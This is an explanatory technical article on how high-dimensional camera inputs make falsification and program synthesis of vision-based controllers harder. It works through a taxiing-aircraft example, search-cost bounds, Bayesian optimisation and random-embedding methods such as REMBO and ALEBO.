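# High-dimensional camera inputs in the testing and synthesis of controllers, and the dimensionality-reduction remedies

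## Camera-based controllers and how they are tested and synthesised

A control system measures some part of the physical world, computes an action from the measurement, and applies that action to keep the measured quantity where its designers want it. A thermostat does this with one number. A self-driving car or a taxiing aircraft may use a camera, which delivers thousands or millions of numbers per frame, and the program that turns those numbers into steering or braking is now often a neural network. When a program has few inputs, engineers have well-developed methods to search for inputs that make the system fail, or to search for a short, readable program that does the same job. Both searches become much harder when the input is an image. Researchers have proposed various ways to shrink the problem, such as searching over descriptions of a scene instead of its pixels, compressing images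 to short codes, or replacing the camera with a learned image generator.

### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft on a runway. Its state is the short list of physical quantities that matter for control, usually positions, angles and speeds. A sensor turns the state into an observation, the controller computes an action from the observation, and an actuator, such as a steering motor or a brake, applies the action to the plant. The action changes the state and therefore the next observation. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. It matters for safety because an error on one camera frame can affect later ones. A misjudged frame may do no harm if the next few correct it, or it may put the vehicle in a position from which the controller misjudges the following frames too.

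Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the loop as a formula that, slightly simplified, comes to this:

o = h(s, ξ),  a = u(o),  s′ = f(s, a)

Here s is the state, ξ is everything else that affects the sensor reading, such as lighting and weather, h is the sensor, u is the controller, and f is the physics that determines the next state s′. In a state-based system, h returns the state unchanged, so the controller receives as many numbers as the state contains and ξ has no effect. In an image-based system, h is a camera. The observation has far more entries than the state, many different images correspond to one state, and h has no known formula.

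### An aircraft on a runway

One small example from aviation recurs in this literature. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Two numbers make up the state: the sideways position p, in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the physics as

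p ← p + v Δt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step, L the distance between front and back wheels (5 metres) and φ the steering angle. Their steering rule is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead. With angles in degrees, the rule gives a steering angle of −3.7. A second later the aircraft has turned by about that many degrees towards the centreline, and it starts to drift back at roughly 0.3 metres per second. It fails if it gets more than 10 metres from the centreline, which is where the runway ends.

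A state-based controller would apply this rule to p and θ directly. The aircraft in the example has only a camera on its right wing, which takes one picture a second. Julian and colleagues cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each 200 by 360 pixel colour picture, converted the rest to greyscale, cut it into 128 square blocks and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each block. This produced an image of 8 by 16 pixels, whose brightness they shifted so that the pixels always average 0.5. A small neural network estimates p and θ from the 128 values, and a linear rule uses the estimates to steer. Their rule issues rudder commands and has different coefficients from the one above. Because the network's last layer is also linear, they merged it with the rule to form a single controller that turns the 128 values into a command. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft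 Taxiing System* (2020) describes the same arrangement in TaxiNet, a Boeing system in which a network estimates the two errors and a handwritten controller steers.

Katz and colleagues used the example for formal proofs, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between tools that prove properties of neural networks, includes a benchmark built on it. Tools must check whether the controller's output stays within the range of a piecewise linear approximation, plus a margin.

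### Falsification

The taxiing controller did well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 100 random simulations under each of four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and about one metre from it in the worst run. Four hundred good runs are still weak evidence about rare failures, and random sampling finds such failures slowly. Falsification uses an optimisation algorithm to choose the next run.

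Simulation-based testing starts from a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. This is commonly a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "from second 0 to second 1, the variable a stays below 1.0". A simulator runs the system on a candidate input and records the result. The run is then reduced to one number, the robustness value, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, work through a run in which a is first 0.5 and then 1.2. The margins are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Because the requirement must hold at every moment, the robustness value is the smaller margin, −0.2, which means that the run violated the requirement by 0.2. If the requirement were that something happen at least once, the robustness value would be the largest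 margin. For two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of their two values.

On the runway, the robustness value is 10 minus the largest distance in metres from the centreline during the run. A run that strays to 7 metres scores 3 and one that strays to 9 metres scores 1. Both runs pass, but the second is the better place to look next for a failure, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

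Many tools make use of that difference through simulated annealing, which Shi and colleagues also chose for their tool, Synthify. The algorithm:

1. picks a random input within the permitted ranges, simulates the system and computes the robustness value, and if the value is negative, reports the input as a counterexample and stops;
2. otherwise changes the input slightly and simulates again;
3. keeps the new input if its value is lower, and if it is higher by some amount Δ, keeps it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T);
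4. lowers T, the "temperature", and returns to step 2, with a fresh random start from time to time, until the budget of time or simulations runs out.

With Δ = 0.5, the chance of accepting the worse input is 61% at T = 1 and under 1% at T = 0.1, so the search can back out of a dead end early on and settles later. The algorithm needs only the system's outputs for given inputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on a formula. Exhausting the budget without finding a violation does not prove that none exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, distinguish falsification from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure (the aim of Julian and colleagues) and estimating how probable failure is.

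*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmarks of a yearly competition for falsification tools, which show how many numbers such a search usually involves. In one, the tool sets the throttle and brake of the first of five cars every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, which makes 40 numbers. In another, it sets three successive target positions for a levitating magnet. In a third, it varies the initial roll, pitch and yaw of an F-16. None of these benchmarks has a camera.

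With a camera it is less obvious what the search should vary. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, consider an automatic braking system that must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, and count every picture the camera could take among its inputs. In a simulated run, however, the simulator renders each picture from the current state and scene, a dependence that *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* treats as part of the problem. A tester can let the search algorithm alter pixels directly, but unrestricted changes mostly produce noise. Katz and colleagues point out that ruling out the noise would require defining, in terms of pixels, all the images that look like a runway. The tester can instead vary the starting position, the sun and the clouds, and let the simulator render the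 images. This search has few variables, but it can only find failures that occur with images the simulator can render.

### Program synthesis

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification or imitates a given controller. The set of all possible programs is far too large to search, so a common approach is to fix the program's form in advance and leave blanks in it. Such a template is a program sketch. For the taxiing aircraft one could write

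φ = a·p + b·θ + c

and let an algorithm find a, b and c. Filling the blanks with −0.74, −0.44 and 0 gives back the steering rule of Katz and colleagues. In general a linear sketch with n inputs and m outputs has m × (n + 1) blanks, the extra one per output being the constant.

Shi and colleagues start from random coefficients, make many slightly altered copies, run each copy and the neural controller on the system, and shift the coefficients according to how closely the copies' outputs matched the neural controller's. For a simulated car whose state is its heading angle η and its distance d from the middle of the road, this produced a steering command of about 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272.

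How much error such a program may contain depends on its use. If it serves as the controller itself, a short program is easier to read and to prove things about than a neural network, but any flaw in it is a flaw in the vehicle. It can also serve as a proxy controller, a faster substitute for the original during testing. Shi and colleagues timed an existing falsification tool making 50 attempts on the simulated car and found that executing the neural network took 409 of about 519 seconds. They instead search with the proxy and run the original controller only when they find a counterexample. If the original controller handles it safely, the counterexample is spurious, and they adjust the coefficients and continue. An inaccurate proxy therefore slows the search but raises no false alarms in the end. It can still cause missed failures, because the original controller checks only the runs that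 went wrong under the proxy.

If the 128 pixel values replace p and θ in the sketch, the number of blanks rises from 3 to 129. The form of the program may also be unsuitable, because sideways position appears in an image as the location of a line, and a weighted sum of brightnesses may be a poor way to find it. Shi and colleagues name images and videos as the main limitation of their method. A proxy that runs only inside a simulator can avoid the problem by taking the true p and θ as its inputs, but it then leaves out any mistakes the original controller makes because of a shadow or a missing centreline dash. A program meant for the vehicle cannot do this because it has only the camera.

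### Ambient, intrinsic and effective dimension

The taxiing image is tiny by camera standards. The emergency-braking benchmark from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which Akinwande and colleagues reuse, has a version with 32 by 32 pixel colour frames, or 3,072 values per frame. Dreossi and colleagues consider a colour frame of 1000 by 600 pixels, which has 1.8 million values, and the number of distinct pictures in that format has more than four million digits. For each output, a linear sketch would have 3,073 blanks with the smaller frame and 1,800,001 with the larger. If a falsifier chose every frame of a run separately, the number of values to choose would also grow with the length of the run, reaching about 731,000 over the 238 control steps of the braking benchmark.

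These raw counts are the ambient dimension, a property of the image format alone. They can badly overstate how much there is to search.

The images that occur vary in far fewer ways. Fixing the average brightness at 0.5 removes one of the 128 degrees of freedom in the taxiing image. The rest do not vary independently, because a runway image depends on the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance along the runway, and the light. The number of independent directions in which real observations vary is their intrinsic dimension. Katz and colleagues generate runway images from four numbers, the two state variables and two more for everything else. Four is a modelling choice rather than a measurement of the intrinsic dimension, but it indicates the scale.

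The effective dimension of a function being searched or imitated is the number of input directions along which it changes. The steering rule takes two inputs but depends only on the sum 0.74p + 0.44θ, so its effective dimension is one. In the taxiing network, the first layer applies eight filters to each half of the image, and the later layers receive only the resulting 16 weighted sums. The network's output can therefore change along at most 16 directions in the 128-dimensional pixel space. These need not match the few directions in which runway images vary, which is one reason why pixel noise that no runway would produce can still change the steering. The robustness value of a whole run is a different function, with its own effective dimension.

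So a remedy may lower one of these numbers without changing the others. A smaller network runs faster but still takes 128 inputs. A list of scene parameters shortens the search for failures but doesn't help a program that has to work from the camera. Evaluating a remedy therefore means identifying which search it shrinks and what it loses in the process.

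## How search cost grows with the number of input variables

### Counting cells

The most basic search cuts the range of each variable into k intervals and examines every combination of intervals, called a cell. With d variables, there are k^d cells. Katz and colleagues used such a grid to prove that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway. They cut the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, which makes 128² = 16,384 cells, few enough for a computer to analyse one by one. If they had instead cut the range of each of the 128 pixels into only two intervals (dark and bright), there would have been 2^128 cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all.

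Refining the grid also takes far more computation in pixel space. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 3.4 × 10^38 with 128.

Unlike a grid search, falsification tools use the results of earlier evaluations to choose the next input. Whether this makes them much better than a grid depends on what the tester can assume about the function.

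### The worst case when only the slope is limited

A search needs some assumption, because if neighbouring inputs could give unrelated values, a million evaluations would reveal nothing about the next one. A common and fairly weak assumption is that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some number L:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Here f would be the robustness value and x the list of inputs. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) gives the classical result on how many evaluations it takes to find the minimum of such a function to within an error ε. The argument is easiest to follow if every input runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any single input.

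A grid search that divides the space into cubes of side 2ε/L and evaluates f at the centre of each will find a value within ε of the true minimum. Every point lies within ε/L of some centre, so f differs by at most ε between the two. The search takes (L/2ε)^d evaluations if L/2ε is a whole number.

To see that no algorithm can guarantee the same result with substantially fewer, imagine an adversary who makes up the function while the search is running:

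1. Whatever point the algorithm evaluates, the adversary reports the value 0.
2. After fewer than (L/2ε)^d − 1 evaluations, the algorithm stops and names a point as its answer.
3. Cubes of side 2ε/L around all these points, including the answer, are too few to fill the space. Some point x* therefore lies more than ε/L from every one of them.
4. The adversary now reveals the function. It is zero everywhere except for a dip centred on x*, whose sides have slope L and which is just narrow enough to miss all the points.

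The function obeys the Lipschitz condition and agrees with every value the adversary reported, but its minimum is below −ε, so the algorithm's answer is wrong by more than ε. The number of evaluations needed is therefore of order (L/ε)^d. Randomizing the algorithm does not avoid this growth. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, covers randomized algorithms by giving the adversary 2n separate places for a dip. An algorithm that examines n points leaves at least half of these places unexamined, so for at least one of them its chance of missing the dip is at least a half.

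Suppose L is 10 metres, so that the robustness value can vary by at most 10 metres over the range of inputs, and the tester wants the lowest value to within 1 metre. Then L/2ε = 5. Two variables need about 25 evaluations, ten need about 9.8 million, and 128 need about 3 × 10^89. The argument also applies directly to falsification. The adversary reports a margin of 1 metre at every point the tester evaluates and places a dip below zero somewhere the tester has not checked.

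Benning concludes that plain grid search is already optimal in this worst case and that gradients do not improve on it, since the function is flat at every point the algorithm tries. Smoothness divides the exponent but leaves the count exponential in d. If the gradient also changes at a limited rate, the count falls to order (L/ε)^(d/2), and if the r-th derivatives are bounded, it falls to order (L/ε)^(d/r).

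The same bound also gives the best error that n evaluations can guarantee. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) puts this error at order n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many evaluations. A similar effect appears in LIPO, an algorithm that draws random candidates and evaluates only those that could still be the optimum given the slope limit. According to *LIPO+* (2024), nearly every candidate passes that test when the dimension is large, so the method turns into random sampling.

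The d in these formulas is the dimension of the set being searched, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates used to describe its points. Benning notes that d equals m for a smooth m-dimensional surface inside a larger space. If runway images formed a smooth four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional pixel space, the exponent would be their intrinsic dimension, 4. A search benefits from this only if it stays on the surface, which requires a way to produce runway images on demand.

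### Bayesian optimisation

When each evaluation is a long simulation, testers often use Bayesian optimisation, which uses extra computation to choose each input well. It models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. After a few evaluations, the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried input. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the algorithm evaluates the input with the best score. The most common acquisition function, expected improvement, is the average amount by which the new value should beat the best so far.

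Bull analysed this method for exact, noise-free evaluations. He assumed that the function belongs to the class associated with the kernel and that its norm, which measures how large and wiggly it is, is bounded. If ν describes the smoothness of the class, the best worst-case error after n evaluations is of order n^(−ν/d). Holding ν fixed as d grows assumes increasingly smooth functions, because functions in the class have square-integrable derivatives up to order ν + d/2. Expected improvement with fixed kernel settings reaches the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when ν is at most 1. For smoother functions, Bull proved only a rate of n^(−1/d), but choosing a small share of the evaluation points at random brings the method close to the optimal rate.

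Users usually re-estimate the kernel settings from the data as the search proceeds, rather than fixing them in advance. Bull constructed smooth functions on which this standard version has a high probability of never getting near the minimum. The estimated scale of variation shrinks too fast, so the model underestimates its uncertainty about regions it has not explored. His example is flat over whole intervals, which is practically impossible under a Gaussian process. Robustness values can easily be flat in this way because the worst moment of a run sets the value. Changing a camera frame after that moment has no effect unless it produces an even worse moment.

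Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first convergence rates for searches with noisy evaluations, such as simulations with random traffic or sensor noise. They bounded the regret, which is the total shortfall from the optimum over T evaluations. Dividing this bound by T bounds the error of the best input tried. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes extremely smooth functions, the regret bound is of order √(T (log T)^(d+1)) for d input variables. The dependence on dimension, which they called surprisingly weak, is weak only when T is enormous. With 1,000 evaluations and natural logarithms, (log T)^(d+1) is about 330 for two variables and about 4 × 10^17 for twenty. Constants aside, the bound for twenty variables is too large to guarantee anything about a search of that length.

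Later work has largely settled how much a better algorithm could gain. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) shows that, for the Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, every algorithm needs at least order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) noisy evaluations in the worst case. According to *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026), the best known algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors that do not grow with d. The same paper raises the lower bound for the squared exponential kernel to order (1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε) / ln ln(1/ε))^d, for inputs on the surface of a sphere. The best algorithms nearly match this bound too, so in that setting the power of d comes from the problem rather than the algorithm.

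Even with the more refined algorithm, the d comes from counting grid cells, as the proof in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) shows. The paper bounds the information gain, the most that n noisy evaluations can reveal about the function, which controls the regret. The proof lays a grid with M intervals per axis over the inputs. The grid points contribute a term of order M^d, and what remains unknown between them contributes a term of order (n/ρ) · M^(−2ν) for the Matérn kernel, where ρ is the noise variance. Choosing M to balance the two terms gives (n/ρ)^(d/(2ν+d)), and the paper proves that this rate cannot be improved.

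The table shows the factor by which the number of evaluations must rise to halve the guaranteed error at each of these rates. The Matérn rows use ν = 2.5, and the last row is a lower bound.

| Assumption | Factor | 2 variables | 10 variables | 128 variables | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited slope, exact values | 2^d | 4 | 1,024 | 3.4 × 10^38 | Benning |
| Slope changes at a limited rate, exact values | 2^(d/2) | 2 | 32 | 1.8 × 10^19 | Benning |
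| Matérn class, exact values | 2^(d/ν) | 1.7 | 16 | 2.6 × 10^15 | Bull |
| Matérn class, noisy values | 2^(2+d/ν) | 7 | 64 | 1.0 × 10^16 | Scarlett and colleagues |

Each step also contains a second search, for the input with the highest acquisition score. This search uses no simulations but runs over the same d variables. Huang and Zhan (2025), in *An Adaptive Dropout Approach for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the score has many local peaks in high dimensions, so the algorithm may stop at a low one and waste a simulation on it. Iwazaki cites about 20 variables as the range commonly considered practical, although many researchers now work on much larger problems. The 40 throttle and brake values of the five-car falsification benchmark exceed that range.

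### Tuning coefficients without gradients

Shi and colleagues fill the blanks in a program sketch by trial. This is a different kind of search, which improves one set of coefficients step by step. The work it takes also grows with the number of coefficients, but under suitable assumptions the growth is linear.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out the price of having no gradients. They assume that the function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one), that its slope is bounded, and that evaluations are noisy but come in pairs that share the same random conditions. In a simulator this means running two versions of a program with the same random seed. The method picks a random direction Z, moves the coefficients θ a small distance u along it, and forms the estimate

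g = [F(θ + uZ) − F(θ)] / u · Z

On average this estimate is very nearly the true gradient, but a single estimate is poor because it measures the slope along only one of d directions. If Z has length √d, the average squared length of the estimate is about d times that of the true gradient. The excess is noise, so the algorithm must take smaller steps to average it out. It needs on the order of d/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε² for a method with access to gradients. Duchi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm restricted to such pairs of runs can do better by more than a constant factor. If the two runs cannot share their random conditions and each sample yields only one value, the worst-case requirement rises to at least order d²/ε².

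For a linear sketch, d is the number of blanks, which is nm + m for n inputs and m outputs. The state-based steering rule has 3 blanks and the pixel version has 129, so the pixel version needs 43 times as many paired runs, other things being equal. A version with 3,072 pixel values needs about 1,000 times as many as the state-based rule. If the program also has to control the brake, the number of blanks doubles in each case, and so does the number of paired runs. Shi and colleagues run many altered copies at every step, which reduces the number of steps but leaves the total number of runs at the same order. A step that averages over about d directions is roughly as good as one with the true gradient, but it takes about d pairs of runs.

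Proportional growth is mild next to 2^d, but it depends on the objective being convex. Fitting a linear sketch to a fixed set of recorded images and steering commands with squared error is a convex problem, but it also has a formula for its gradient, so the search can use the gradient and avoid the penalty entirely. Once the program drives the simulated vehicle, its coefficients influence which images it receives next, and the objective is in general no longer convex. The rate of Duchi and colleagues is then only a rough guide to how much search it takes to improve a given program, and a much better program may exist elsewhere.

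### Video

A closed-loop failure usually develops over many frames. Ten seconds of video at 20 frames a second, with 128 pixels per frame, contains 10 × 20 × 128 = 25,600 values. Splitting each value's range into two intervals would make a grid of about 10^7706 cells. If the simulator computes everything that follows from the aircraft's starting position and heading, the search over the same ten seconds still involves only those two variables.

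For synthesis, the length of the video matters only if the program uses earlier frames. A linear sketch that reads only the current frame has 129 coefficients per output, while one that reads all ten seconds has 25,601. The frames are far from independent, though, because at 5 metres per second the aircraft moves only 25 centimetres between frames.

### Why some pixel failures become easier to find

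If large inputs only made searching harder, testers would struggle to find any pixel pattern that fools an image-based network. With access to gradients, finding one often becomes easier as the number of pixels grows. A linear score shows why:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose a tester may change each pixel by at most δ. The change that raises the score most is to brighten every pixel with a positive weight by δ and darken every pixel with a negative weight by δ. Each pixel then adds δ times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

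δ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The tester can read this pattern from the signs of the weights without searching. In an example where the steering command is in degrees, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is +0.5 or −0.5, a change of δ = 0.02 per pixel is hard to see. It shifts the command by up to 1.28 degrees with 128 pixels and up to 30.7 degrees with 3,072 pixels. If half the weights are positive and half negative, the pattern leaves the average brightness unchanged, so the taxiing controller's preprocessing would not remove it.

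Random noise of the same strength shifts the output far less, because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, the typical shift is 0.5 × 0.02 × √d, or 0.11 degrees for 128 pixels and 0.55 degrees for 3,072. The ratio of the shift from the aligned pattern to the shift from random noise grows as √d. Random trials can therefore make a controller look robust when a nearby image would cause a large error.

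The effect requires the sum of the absolute weights to grow with d. If the score were the average of all the pixels, each weight would be 1/d and the sum would be 1 for any image size. For a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights, and the calculation is accurate only for changes small enough that the network behaves almost linearly. A tester who can run the network but not look inside it has to estimate the gradient from evaluations, so the number of evaluations again depends on the number of directions to measure.

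This is consistent with the adversary argument, because the adversary's function is flat wherever the algorithm evaluates it, whereas a linear score has the same useful slope everywhere. The two results also concern different goals. A tester who wants any image that makes the output go wrong needs only one successful direction. Showing that no failure exists, or finding every distinct kind of failure, requires covering the whole space, so the number of cells matters again.

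Finding images that a camera could really produce is also hard. Katz and colleagues note that earlier work found sequences of pixel noise that took the taxiing aircraft off the runway, but that this approach misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. Those changes alter many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way, so they lie far outside the small range that δ allows. Widening the range would include them, but also a vast number of meaningless images. Even under the very generous assumption that an image is plausible whenever each of its 128 pixels falls within a particular half of the brightness range, only one random image in 3.4 × 10^38 would qualify.

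### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The exponential bounds rest on functions constructed so that an algorithm learns nothing from the points it tries. *Every Call is Precious* notes that these functions are typically nearly constant except for spikes, and have limited practical relevance. Benning similarly argues that a function chosen at random is unlikely to have a zero gradient at every point the algorithm tries. Bull adds that a fixed, evenly spread set of points achieves the optimal worst-case rate, although any good adaptive method would beat it in practice. Worst-case rates are therefore a poor way to choose between algorithms.

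Under strong enough assumptions, the convergence rate does not depend on the number of variables. One such assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the function's current value and its minimum. If the gradient also changes at a limited rate, each step of gradient descent reduces that gap by a constant factor. The inequality rules out flat spots other than global minima. Robustness values will often violate it, since there are usually safe scenes in which small changes do not affect the closest approach.

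How pessimistic the worst case is for a particular controller depends on how that controller fails. If its steering gets gradually worse as the sun sinks, the robustness value also falls gradually, and a search can follow the decrease toward a failure. If a detector works well at every sun angle except a narrow band where it misses the car ahead, the robustness landscape is much like the adversary's, level with one hidden dip. A tester usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

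Most methods for high-dimensional search assume a particular structure. Huang and Zhan survey some that assume only a few variables matter, some that assume the function is a sum of parts with few variables each, and some, such as random embeddings, that assume it varies mainly within a low-dimensional subspace. Performance can drop sharply if the assumption fails. Huang and Zhan's own method avoids such assumptions. It starts by optimising all the variables at once, then optimises one fewer each time a new point brings no improvement, which gradually turns a global search into a local one.

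By its design, the taxiing network's output depends on the 128 pixels only through 16 weighted sums. A grid with two intervals per sum has 2^16 = 65,536 cells, which is manageable for a single frame, compared with 3.4 × 10^38 for the pixel grid. A run of 20 frames has 320 such sums, and the same coarse grid then has about 2 × 10^96 cells unless the tester also uses the physics that links each frame to the next.

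## What a projection to fewer dimensions preserves and loses

The 16 weighted sums in the taxiing network are a projection of its 128 pixels. Engineers often cannot read such a projection directly from a network, because the network is inaccessible or because the function of interest is the robustness value of a whole run. They can still project the input to fewer dimensions and hope that nothing important is lost, but how well this works depends on what the projection preserves. Some methods preserve the range of values a function can take, some preserve distances between images, and some preserve only the identity of each image's neighbours.

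### Random embeddings

Wang, Hutter and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* that a search can benefit from a low effective dimension without knowing which directions matter. They define the effective dimension dₑ of a function f of D variables as the dimension of the smallest linear subspace such that moving at right angles to it never changes f.

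The method, REMBO, draws the entries of a D × d matrix A independently from a standard normal distribution. It uses Bayesian optimisation to search over vectors y with d entries, and evaluates f at Ay, which has D entries. If d is at least dₑ, then with probability one, every input x has a corresponding y with f(Ay) = f(x). The random subspace therefore contains a point where f takes its best value.

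To prove this, let the columns of a matrix Φ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace that matters, so f depends only on the dₑ numbers Φᵀx. Then f(Ay) equals f(x) if ΦᵀAy = Φᵀx, which is a set of dₑ linear equations in d unknowns. The entries of ΦᵀA are independent normal random numbers, so its rows are linearly independent with probability one and a solution exists.

The taxiing aircraft's steering rule depends on p and θ only through 0.74p + 0.44θ. If the random line is p = 0.5y, θ = −0.8y, this sum equals 0.018y, which takes every value as y varies, so a search over y alone can produce every steering command. But to reproduce the command for an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, y has to be about 206, which corresponds to an aircraft 103 metres off the centreline with a heading error of −164 degrees. The theorem permits this because it places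 no limits on the inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested REMBO on a standard two-variable function to which they added up to a billion variables with no effect. The extra variables did not impair the search, a result the team had also proved. With a two-dimensional embedding, 13 of 50 runs failed because the optimum lay outside the part of the embedding that REMBO searched. Splitting the budget of 500 evaluations among four independent embeddings cut the estimated failure rate from 26% to about 0.5%. Wang and colleagues also warn against using the method blindly. When they tuned a body-part classifier whose 14 parameters all seemed to matter, ordinary Bayesian optimisation could beat a three-dimensional embedding.

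### When the inputs have limits

Pixel values range from black to white, so they can be rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the possible inputs form a box. When Ay falls outside this box, REMBO clips it to the nearest point in it.

Wang and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, but it assumes that f depends on only dₑ of the original variables. Clipping is then harmless, because a suitable y gives those variables their correct values, which lie inside the box, and clipping alters only the others. An image-based controller rarely meets this assumption, because it responds to weighted sums over many pixels, and clipping any of those pixels changes the sums. The theorem also requires a larger search range for y than REMBO uses in practice.

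Clipping affects nearly every candidate. In a four-dimensional embedding with REMBO's default range, a typical y has length 2.3. Each pixel of Ay is then a normal random number with a standard deviation of 2.3, and has about a one in three chance of falling between −1 and 1. The chance that all 128 pixels of a taxiing image fall in that range is about 10⁻⁶¹. Clipping makes about two thirds of the pixels fully black or fully white.

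Letham, Calandra and colleagues (2020), in *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attributed REMBO's uneven results largely to this clipping. Clipping makes the linear map nonlinear, by a different amount on each face of the box. A Gaussian process usually assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, so it models the distorted function badly even when the original was easy to model. They also found another distortion that occurs even without clipping. A step along one coordinate of y changes all the original variables at once, whereas the usual kernel treats the coordinates as separate.

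An earlier variant called HeSBO avoids clipping by setting each original variable equal to a randomly chosen coordinate of y, with a random sign. These values stay inside the box, but two important variables may get the same coordinate and then can't vary independently. With six important variables and twelve coordinates, the chance that all six get different coordinates is (12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/12⁶, or 22%.

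Letham and colleagues made several repairs and called the result ALEBO:

- They restrict the search to values of y that map inside the box. These restrictions are linear inequalities, which standard optimisers can handle.
- They replace the usual kernel with one that allows for interactions between coordinates. It has 21 parameters instead of 6 for a six-dimensional embedding. On a six-variable test function hidden among 100 variables, a model with the usual kernel learned nothing and predicted the average everywhere, while the new kernel predicted unseen points accurately.
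- They scale each row of the random matrix to length one and use more dimensions than the function needs, because forbidding points outside the box makes it likelier that the embedding misses the optimum.

Adding dimensions to the embedding makes it more likely to contain the optimum, but also enlarges the search space. When six of 100 variables are important, a six-dimensional embedding almost never contains the optimum, a twelve-dimensional one contains it about half the time, and a twenty-dimensional one almost always does. A function with six effective dimensions may therefore need a search over twenty, which is about where ordinary Bayesian optimisation traditionally starts to perform poorly.

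ALEBO had the best average result on three artificial problems with 100 to 1,000 variables. It also beat the other linear embeddings at tuning 72 parameters of a simulated six-legged robot's gait, but CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that builds no model of the function, did better. Letham and colleagues suspect that discontinuities explain this, since a tiny change in gait can make the robot fall. Falsification can produce similar discontinuities, for instance when a detector suddenly stops detecting the car ahead.

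Even with repairs to the search, every candidate image Ay is a blend of a few random noise patterns. The guarantee f(Ay) = f(x) means that some blend produces the same value as a real runway image x, but that blend need not look like a runway. A random embedding of pixels can therefore speed up the search for noise that makes a controller fail. It does not help find failures on images a camera could produce, because it relies on the function's low effective dimension and ignores which images occur in practice.

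### Whether the search needs an embedding at all

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argued that a default setting caused much of the trouble that ordinary Bayesian optimisation has beyond about 20 variables. The usual kernel gives two inputs at distance r the correlation

exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. When every variable runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random points is D/6. With ℓ = 0.5, the correlation at that distance is exp(−D/3), which is 0.51 for two variables, 0.0003 for 24 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 128. The model then treats nearly every point as unrelated to every other and learns almost nothing from its observations.

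Hvarfner and colleagues make the expected length scale grow in proportion to √D, which keeps the correlation at a typical distance the same for any number of variables D. With this change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation came first or second on five benchmark tasks with 124 to 6,392 variables, against competitors that included subspace methods. The exponential lower bounds still stand, because they hold for functions of a fixed roughness, and a longer length scale assumes that the function gets smoother as variables are added. Hvarfner and colleagues expect specialised methods to do better when the tester knows that the function has the structure those methods assume.

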